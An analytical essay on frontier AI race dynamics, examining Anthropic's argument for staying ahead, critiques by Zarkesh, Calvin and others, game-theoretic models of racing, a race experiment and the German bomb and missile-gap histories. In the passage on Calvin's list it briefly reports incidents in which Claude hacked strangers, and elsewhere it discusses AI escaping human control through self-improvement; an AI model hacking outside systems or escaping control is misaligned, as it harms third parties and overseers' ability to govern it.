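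The claim that influence requires being at the frontier has a scientific version and a political one. Anthropic gave the scientific version in that same official account in 2023, arguing that some of the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. Researchers could test this by checking how many safety findings from older models still hold on new ones. If most do, a safety lab could work a year behind the frontier and lose little.

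Amodei gave a related reason in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. Before leaving OpenAI, he and his colleagues had come to believe that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models, and that it would be hugely important. They concluded that they "really needed to do a good job of building it". He said that developers grow these models more than they build them, which makes the models unpredictable and hard to control. That is a good reason to build AI carefully, but a company can do that without leading.

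Whether a reason to take part is also a reason to lead depends on how much extra influence the leader has, compared with how much more it speeds up everyone else. Suppose a company can trail by two years, stay a few months behind the leader, or lead. Its influence on rivals lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if it trails, 2 if it stays close and 2.5 if it leads. Trailing adds no risk through acceleration. Staying close adds 0.5 points, because a follower mostly repeats what others have done, and leading adds 1.5, because the leader shows everyone what is possible. Overall, trailing lowers the risk by 0.5 points, staying close by 1.5 and leading by 1. In this example the company should stay close, even though it would have the most influence as leader.

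These numbers are invented. With the same downsides, leading would be the best choice if the leader's influence cut the risk by more than 3 points. The choice depends on how steeply influence rises near the top. Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that influence is much greater at the frontier, but several companies can be there at once, so his experience might support being a close second as well as being first.

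Even if leading is best overall, not every threat to the lead is necessarily bad for safety. Suppose a ten-week lead lowers the risk by 1 point. A two-week delay for testing then raises the risk by about 0.2 points, and the company should accept the delay if the tests remove more risk than that. In a meeting, it is easy to make the mistake of counting the risk the delay adds and forgetting the risk the tests could remove, because the person who wants a delay has to point to a specific danger, while anyone who opposes it can just mention OpenAI.

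### Where money becomes a safety measure

Making money takes on a moral purpose once a company decides it must build frontier models. These models need enormous numbers of chips, which the company has to pay for with revenue or investors' money. If safety requires influence, and influence requires frontier models, then selling software to a bank contributes to safety by helping to pay for those models.

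Before taking this step, a company has to weigh profit against safety. Afterwards, safety also becomes a reason to seek profit, because turning down money means giving up some safety. This may be correct, and even CA23, a critic of the strategy, counts commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy. But the company should be able to show that extra money goes to things that reduce risk, and that it couldn't have had the same influence with less. The reasoning doesn't specify how much is enough. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The prospectus also warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is hard to say what a company worth $2 trillion could do for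 safety that one worth $1 trillion could not.

The business analyst Ben Thompson thinks that ordinary economics explains most of what Anthropic does. Thompson (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models that free, mostly Chinese, models soon imitate. In his view, a company needs to own the relationship with the people who use AI to escape this, so any AI company would want the best product and as many users as possible. He thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies wanting them.

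Thompson has some sympathy for people who call Anthropic's warnings marketing. In April 2026 the company said its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. When the US government then ordered it to cut off all foreign users, Anthropic objected, and a cynic could ask why it was fighting a government that took the danger seriously. But a passage apparently from the same essay, which the writer Molly White copied onto her website in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, rejects the cynical reading and says the safety justifications work because Anthropic's people believe them. They think nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough, and this excuses one decision after another.

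This is an outsider's guess about motives. If it is right, sincerity is less reassuring than it sounds, because a manager who believes that the money is for safety has no reason to re-examine the decision, whereas one who uses safety as a pretext at least knows that the real reason is money.

### The three stages in Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh describes something like this at Anthropic, which he joined in October 2024 to do research on models that operate computers. He left about three months before publishing his letter on November 26, 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He thinks the founding premise was sincere, that Anthropic selects altruistic people, and that Amodei is driven by immense care for the world. But if you believe your company is likelier than others to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead,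 and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

He says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable, not merely acceptable. He adds that competitive pressure weakened its safety policies, including its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

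The early doubts are hard to find in Anthropic's public statements. When the company announced its first big funding round in May 2021, Amodei said its goal was research that would let it build more capable, general and reliable systems. He expected to concentrate on research at first, but he didn't sound unsure about capabilities. Zarkesh joined more than three years later, so he presumably learned of the doubts from colleagues. They may have been real but kept private. Anthropic's conduct in 2022 fits Zarkesh's account better, since the company trained the first version of Claude that spring, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research.

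The evidence for the middle stage is better. In a public account of its views in 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had begun to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. That is very close to what Zarkesh describes. A month later, however, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a promise to stay behind the leader, and people who followed the company later disagreed about whether it had ever implied one.

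Any such restraint was short-lived. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its largest Claude 3 model beat its peers on most common benchmarks. By 2026 the company was defending its place at the frontier in *Claude's Constitution*.

Anthropic's conduct fits Zarkesh's description of the last stage better than its public statements do. Its heavy spending on automating AI research, which Nathan Calvin criticised in October, is what one would expect if Zarkesh is right. But in June, Gordon Goldstein wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) that Anthropic was urging its rivals to pursue AI arms control, and in November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently push ahead while no rule exists and ask for a rule that binds everyone. Zarkesh also left before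 Amodei's autumn essays on pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up), so his description of the last stage may be accurate for the summer but out of date by the time he published it.

Together, these statements support Zarkesh's account of the direction in which Anthropic moved, but not such a clear sequence, because Anthropic was already talking to investors about winning while it was telling the public about restraint.

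### Why a careful leader needs careless rivals

Zarkesh's main claim is that this strategy gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its rivals. If they turned out to be nearly as careful as Anthropic, its lead would do almost nothing for safety, and the strategy would only speed up AI development.

He thinks this affects individuals as well as the institution. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He was proud of his own work, but the possibility that it was harmful became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns. His own biases were harder to notice because his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared them.

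His example is from November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. He says outsiders may not realise how much OpenAI gave away, because these figures, and the rate at which they improve, are some of the most closely guarded information at frontier labs. OpenAI published them without any assurance that anyone would do the same. He calls this "a true olive branch", because companies that want to slow down together need a shared way to measure how fast they are going.

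Someone who distrusts OpenAI can easily find a strategic motive for limits based on pretraining loss. Zarkesh himself suggests that OpenAI may expect such limits to suit its competitive position. He also admits that pretraining loss is a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, since that also depends on later training and safeguards. He worries that almost any proposal will face reasonable objections like these, and that even Anthropic may find it hard to tell whether it is objecting because the proposal is bad or because Anthropic would lose its lead.

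The suspicion could still be correct. Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders comes from years of working with them, and a rival's safety measure can be both useful and self-interested. But by Anthropic's own theory, the motive often shouldn't matter. In a race to the top, companies copy good practices under market pressure, so a rival publishing something useful for selfish reasons is what the theory predicts. Motives matter much more for an agreement to slow down, where each company has to trust the others to keep to its spirit when nobody can check. Zarkesh expects any pacing agreement to leave some conduct that can't be checked, even with outside evaluators.

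The theory also weakens the argument for staying ahead, because if Anthropic succeeds in making its rivals more careful, it has less reason to lead them. Amodei says that the company's record validates the strategy, but the better that record is, the weaker the case that only Anthropic can be trusted to lead. He could reply that rivals keep improving only while someone sets an example, but he has himself written that a company can do that without leading, though with less effect.

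Zarkesh also blames Anthropic for speeding up the race, which he thinks it did by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He says it also helped China, because Chinese developers can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. He believes its hawkish view of China and its competitors has hampered cooperation. He offers no measurements for any of these claims, and his job running research infrastructure would not have given him special insight into decisions at OpenAI or in Beijing.

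He also credits Anthropic with doing alignment research, working with lawmakers, setting an example on safety and openness, and making many more people aware of AI's dangers. He praises its recent sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators. He doesn't want the company to close. He thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good, and that its existence can now be justified without a low opinion of everyone else.

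### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Amodei had defended the strategy a month earlier, when he answered Calvin's list. Mowshowitz reads the list as a question about whether Anthropic is a safety company or an ordinary competitor. Some of its nine items concern the company's candour. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that claim. It had also written a second, weaker safety policy with no binding rules about how it uses models internally.

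Amodei thanked Calvin and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism basically every day. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress better, and he defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. But he disagreed with the list's main point because many of its items follow from a strategy he says Anthropic has always had.

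That appears to contradict Zarkesh, who says the strategy changed, but both could be right. Anthropic may always have meant to influence the industry by example, and may later have come to believe that this required being at the front rather than near it.

Amodei then listed choices from the past year that were good for safety but commercially costly, and said they far outweighed Calvin's items. Besides supporting California's SB 53, using biological filters and delaying Mythos, Anthropic had clashed with the US Department of War, refused to sell to companies based in China, published long reports on its models and pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

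Most of these choices cost money but didn't weaken Anthropic's position, so they reveal little about how far it would go to keep its lead. Giving away stock makes the owners poorer but doesn't delay the next model. Refusing Chinese customers loses sales but gives no American rival a technical advantage. Even holding back Mythos didn't require Anthropic to stop using it or to stop work on its successor. Only decisions that slowed its own research would show whether the company will put safety ahead of its lead.

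There are now a few such cases, including the delayed training run and the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety that Zarkesh praises. Both decisions slow capabilities work directly. They show that Anthropic accepts some threats to its lead, but Zarkesh claimed only that the bar was very high, and a few exceptions are consistent with that. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. If Anthropic published how long each delay lasted and how far ahead it thought it was at the time, outsiders could judge how high the bar is.

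Calvin also complained that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House meeting on September 29, 2026, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The remark would sum up the staying-ahead argument. Amodei evidently didn't disown it, since he included it among the things that Anthropic could have handled better. But Calvin's list doesn't name the speaker or give the rest of the conversation, and Basu's report of the day quotes Amodei only as stressing that the accord was "a start", so it would be unfair to treat the remark as company policy.

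### Two different reasons to want a lead

CA23 infers Anthropic's strategy from what the company does. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. Finally, it will complete the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in ability that recursive self-improvement might cause, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive action to make the world safe from other dangerous AI.

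Amodei gives a different reason to lead. In his account, Anthropic leads so that others will copy it, whereas in CA23's it leads so that it has time to stop for a while. A company that wants others to copy it should share its safety methods and be glad when rivals catch up on safety. A company that wants time to stop needs its rivals to be well behind in ability, and should worry whenever they gain on it. People inside a company who hold both reasons can defend nearly any decision with one or the other.

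CA23 gives several arguments for the strategy before arguing against it. Making the world permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and the strategy is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full. If the danger of misaligned AI turned out to be negligible, it might be the best plan available. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power. To accept that last argument, the public would have to believe that Anthropic's staff are an exception, and people who already distrust the company will hear it as an admission.

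CA23 argues against the strategy on the grounds that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, a great deal of racing will have gained very little time in which to stop. A short lead is less of a problem for Amodei's version of the strategy, since rivals can copy a company that is only slightly ahead.

In November 2026, a group of critics attacked Anthropic for wanting power at all. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. The statement also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits itself. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its attempt to amass power "in the name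 of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

The signatories disagree about much else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the founders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, but also Guillaume Verdon, who became known for arguing that AI should advance faster. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Such a varied group shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but few of its members have worked there, and their three-sentence statement is too short to include evidence.

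The critics acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. They don't deny in their statement that Anthropic might be the most careful of the frontier developers. A defender could fairly complain that the company gets more criticism than less careful rivals because it admits the danger. The reply is that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people and money that might otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, so the accuracy of that reputation matters more.

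The charge about lobbying has some support. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its endorsement of the far weaker SB 53. The contrast leaves out that Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, and that after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

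After Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of its proposals, partly because ideas like pacing were so new that Anthropic hadn't worked out how to write them into law. That could well be true, since Amodei had published those ideas only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still took it as a very bad sign that Anthropic was circulating such a bill as late as September. Legislators tend to bargain from the first text they receive, and this one had no provision for slowing the leading companies down.

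### The same step at other companies

OpenAI made the staying-ahead argument first, in its 2018 Charter, when several of Anthropic's future founders worked there. Less than a year later, in March 2019, it set up a company that could take investors' money, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and talented staff to fulfil its mission.

But the Charter also set a limit by promising that OpenAI would help a careful rival that was close to AGI. Under that promise, losing the lead would not always have been bad for safety, because a good rival could win. Someone who fully accepts the argument for staying ahead would see no reason for the promise, because they would consider no rival good enough to lead.

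In 2023 Altman gave another safety reason for moving fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If it arrived later, there would be more spare computing power in the world, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. This argument doesn't require a low opinion of rivals, but it assumes that OpenAI's own progress won't bring forward the building of more computing power, and the company has since become one of the largest buyers of computing power. Basu reports that in September 2026 Altman cited safety as a reason for delay, saying OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

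DeepMind got the money it needed by selling itself to Google in 2014, so its founders didn't have to argue that success with customers was part of a safety mission. Musk's stated reason for building AI at xAI was that it was happening anyway, which is not a reason to be first.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hardly needs a safety argument for leading. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, have largely dismissed critics who say that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Amodei and Altman have called for a slowdown. Someone who sees no such danger can want to lead for ordinary business reasons. Meta has still spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, so a company doesn't need a safety argument to race. The argument makes more difference to people who do believe in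 the danger, such as the researchers Anthropic hires, because without it they would have a strong reason to hold back.

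## Whether AI development is a race, and what believing it does

A developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety usually assumes that it is in a race. In one sense it plainly is, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all hurrying to build much the same thing. But people who talk of a race often also mean that hurrying is each company's best move, given what the others are likely to do. Katja Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this second claim doesn't follow from the first.

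Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, imagines chess champions playing ferociously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are competing, but anyone who wants a prize has chosen a terrible strategy. She thinks confusing this kind of competition with a real race matters because people use the need to win to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on getting rivals to slow down. Both justifications require that moving fast actually benefits the developer, not just that rivals act as if it does.

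Grace compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing the neighbours pull hard would not be a good reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square. Whether hurrying benefits a city depends on what the horses contain, which Grace doesn't try to settle, and on what each city expects the others to do.

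### Two games

Suppose two developers can each race or pace. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including its own survival. Our payoff comes first in each pair.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival paces, a developer gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and the rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. The only way to avoid this outcome is to change the payoffs, for example with a law that punishes racing.

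In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Here the payoffs are different:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pace** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now prefers pacing together to beating a rival that paces, perhaps because it thinks a hurried victory might kill everyone. Its best move depends on what it expects. Let *q* be the chance that the rival paces. On average, pacing gives us 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), which is 1 + 3*q*. Racing gives us 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 + *q*. Pacing is better when

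1 + 3*q* > 2 + *q*

which means that *q* must be more than one half.

If we think the rival has a 60% chance of pacing, pacing is worth 2.8 to us and racing 2.6. At 40%, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. So two developers that would both prefer mutual pacing will both race if each puts the other's chance of pacing at 40%, and each will get 2 instead of 4. Neither has to be greedy or reckless, or even think badly of the other, since a developer may expect a well-meaning rival to race out of distrust. Afterwards, each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right. In this game, the incentive to think badly of rivals that Zarkesh saw at Anthropic could be enough to cause a race.

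Holding back is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only about 41%. If a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome, the developer should race, even though it trusts each rival quite a lot. This is one reason a company might promise to pause only if others do.

The threshold of one half also depends on the payoffs. If pacing while a rival races were worth 0 to us instead of 1, pacing would be the better choice only if *q* were above two thirds. If racing against a racer were worth only 1, the same as being left behind, we would never lose anything by pacing. People who disagree about whether AI is a race often disagree about how bad it is to lose and how bad a race is for everyone in it.

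### A model of cutting corners

Real developers also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

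A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. This is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds the same tiny amount of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

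*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams then halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capability usually makes things worse. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
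|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes more risk the closer the runner-up is. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

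In most cases, though, founding another AI company raises the risk in this model. Anthropic's founders could fairly object that every team in the model has the same values and no way to make the others safer, so it leaves out their reasons for founding the company. The model shows what follows from its assumptions and contains no evidence about real companies.

The model is more useful for showing the effects of distrust. The OpenAI founders who feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis were describing an *e* close to 1. A company that tells its staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe also raises *e*. In the model, this makes every company cut more corners, including the one that raised it.

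The result about information and the stag hunt, where developers need to know more about each other before they can safely pace, involve different kinds of knowledge, so they need not conflict. A leader has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is only a week behind, but a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival is keeping to an agreement. The same figures may reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

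### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country that would probably win. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but heads of AI companies use many of the same premises. According to the paper, people who favour racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

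One paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which two racers each get a payoff of 2, and argues that this is too high because a race could end in catastrophe. Misaligned AI is only one way that could happen. A ruler could use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened country could start a war to stop its rival, or people could gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing so. Alignment research alone wouldn't solve these other problems. They need laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which often take years however fast AI advances.

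Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two replies to the argument that safety research needs frontier models. First, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Second, much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that can't stop when a model fails them. For these reasons, they lower the payoff for two racers from 2 to 1.

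They also lower the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. Rivals might steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. A burst of recursive self-improvement could produce a much larger lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the result.

Racing alone is now worth 3, the same as pacing together, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and pacing is worth 0. Racing is therefore never worse than pacing, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races, so a country that looked only at this table would still race.

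Their conclusion therefore also depends on our choice changing the rival's. Racing gives the rival a reason to race, whereas if we hold back, we can still offer an agreement or threaten sanctions. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no such rival exists. They also suggest that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. If so, and if our joining the race makes extinction much more likely, holding back could be better even when the rival races.

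The argument that holding back would influence rivals is weaker for a company than for a superpower. The United States would remove China's main reason to hurry if it held back, but if Anthropic did so, OpenAI would still have to worry about Google.

### The case that falling behind is dangerous

The strongest reason to fear falling behind is recursive self-improvement. If AI does most AI research, a company three months ahead has better researchers than its rivals and can use them to get further ahead. A small lead could then become permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that the United States needed to stay well ahead of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver".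 The leader could use part of its lead to get safety right.

Holding back also gives a developer little protection, because if a reckless rival builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, the careful company's staff will die too. They will have faced most of the danger of a race while giving up their chance to influence how it ended. Someone can accept this argument without being greedy or nationalistic, which may be why it appeals to people who joined AI companies because they were worried about AI.

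The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that self-improvement is a possible reason to expect a lasting lead, but they doubt it would be enough. The improvement would have to be exponential, whereas most technologies give diminishing returns, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow the leader down. They also argue that a leader in AI tends to help others advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. A few countries and companies have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

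The example of o1 is good evidence about products but weaker evidence about a company that uses its best model only for its own research, because rivals can't copy a model they have never seen unless they steal it. Self-improvement is also no longer purely hypothetical, since Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Nobody yet knows how far self-improvement would go before something slowed it down.

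Rendall and colleagues make a different objection to Aschenbrenner. They argue that a lead helps safety only if the leader chooses to slow down and use the time for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would treat safety as an important goal, but they see little sign of that in the current administration. A company's investors might be just as reluctant to see it give up a lead they had paid for.

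People who expect very fast self-improvement have the most reason to fear losing the race, but also the most reason to fear winning it, because the faster a system improves, the less time its developers have to find out whether they have aligned it. If alignment is hard, the winner would be the first to lose control of its system. Falling behind is most dangerous if self-improvement is fast and alignment turns out to be fairly easy, since the winner would then control what it had built.

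### An experiment with a small race

Few researchers have observed how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the choices of the 338 who passed a comprehension test and finished in time, whose average age was 28. Each participant played a company competing with one other person.

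Each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

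Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the game. Only players who won or tied the race faced this risk. It equaled the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Someone who chose unsafe half the time in the 60% version therefore faced a 30% risk.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The equal rates at 60% and 90% contradicted Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be safer at 90%. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

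Differences between the players, rather than the level of risk, may explain the lower rate at the two higher risks. The researchers added the 10% version later, and about 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When they adjusted for nationality and other differences, the rates in the three versions no longer differed significantly.

The game's structure may explain why so many people took risks. Against a rival who always chooses safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises a player's average earnings from 59 units to about 99. The prize goes to whoever is ahead by any margin, so the experiment can show how people behave in a race but not whether AI development is one.

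The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. For a player who had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. This fits many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often copy their opponent's last move.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis. That result barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and a similar analysis that left out players' first choices did not meet it (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that didn't separate cases by players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. Fernández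 Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect.

Online volunteers, and the students who take part in many such experiments, are poor stand-ins for AI companies. Each participant decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake. A company might be more careful because it has lawyers, a board and staff who may object, and because it can talk to its rivals. But it also has investors, and most of the people it endangers are outsiders, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Those differences might make a company less careful. The copying is still a reason to look for the same habit in companies, especially since it appears in other experiments. The result about falling behind is too fragile to justify even that by itself.

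### The German bomb

A historical case is a better test of how people respond when they learn that a race isn't real. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany.

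Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?*. When the laboratory at Los Alamos opened the next year, its scientists were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Their mistake was understandable, because they had no way of knowing this.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to go home. He wrote in a 1985 memoir that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

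Rotblat also recalled why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

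This doesn't prove that the fear of Germany had been an excuse. A scientist could have joined because of Hitler and stayed because of Japan. Security officials pressed Rotblat to keep his reasons to himself, so his colleagues had little chance to discuss them. Some who stayed tried to influence how the bomb would be used. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, and about 70 scientists signed it. But the German threat had brought many of these people into the project, and only one of them left when it disappeared. By then the others had colleagues there, an almost finished bomb and new reasons to finish it.

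### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American experts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later wrote that they believed they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But according to Belfield, the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up a large force of intercontinental missiles.

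In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 the head of the American bomber force thought the Soviets might have a thousand intercontinental ballistic missiles. New intelligence that autumn showed they had four. The United States had about forty, so the missile gap was in its favour, but it still went on to deploy a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles.

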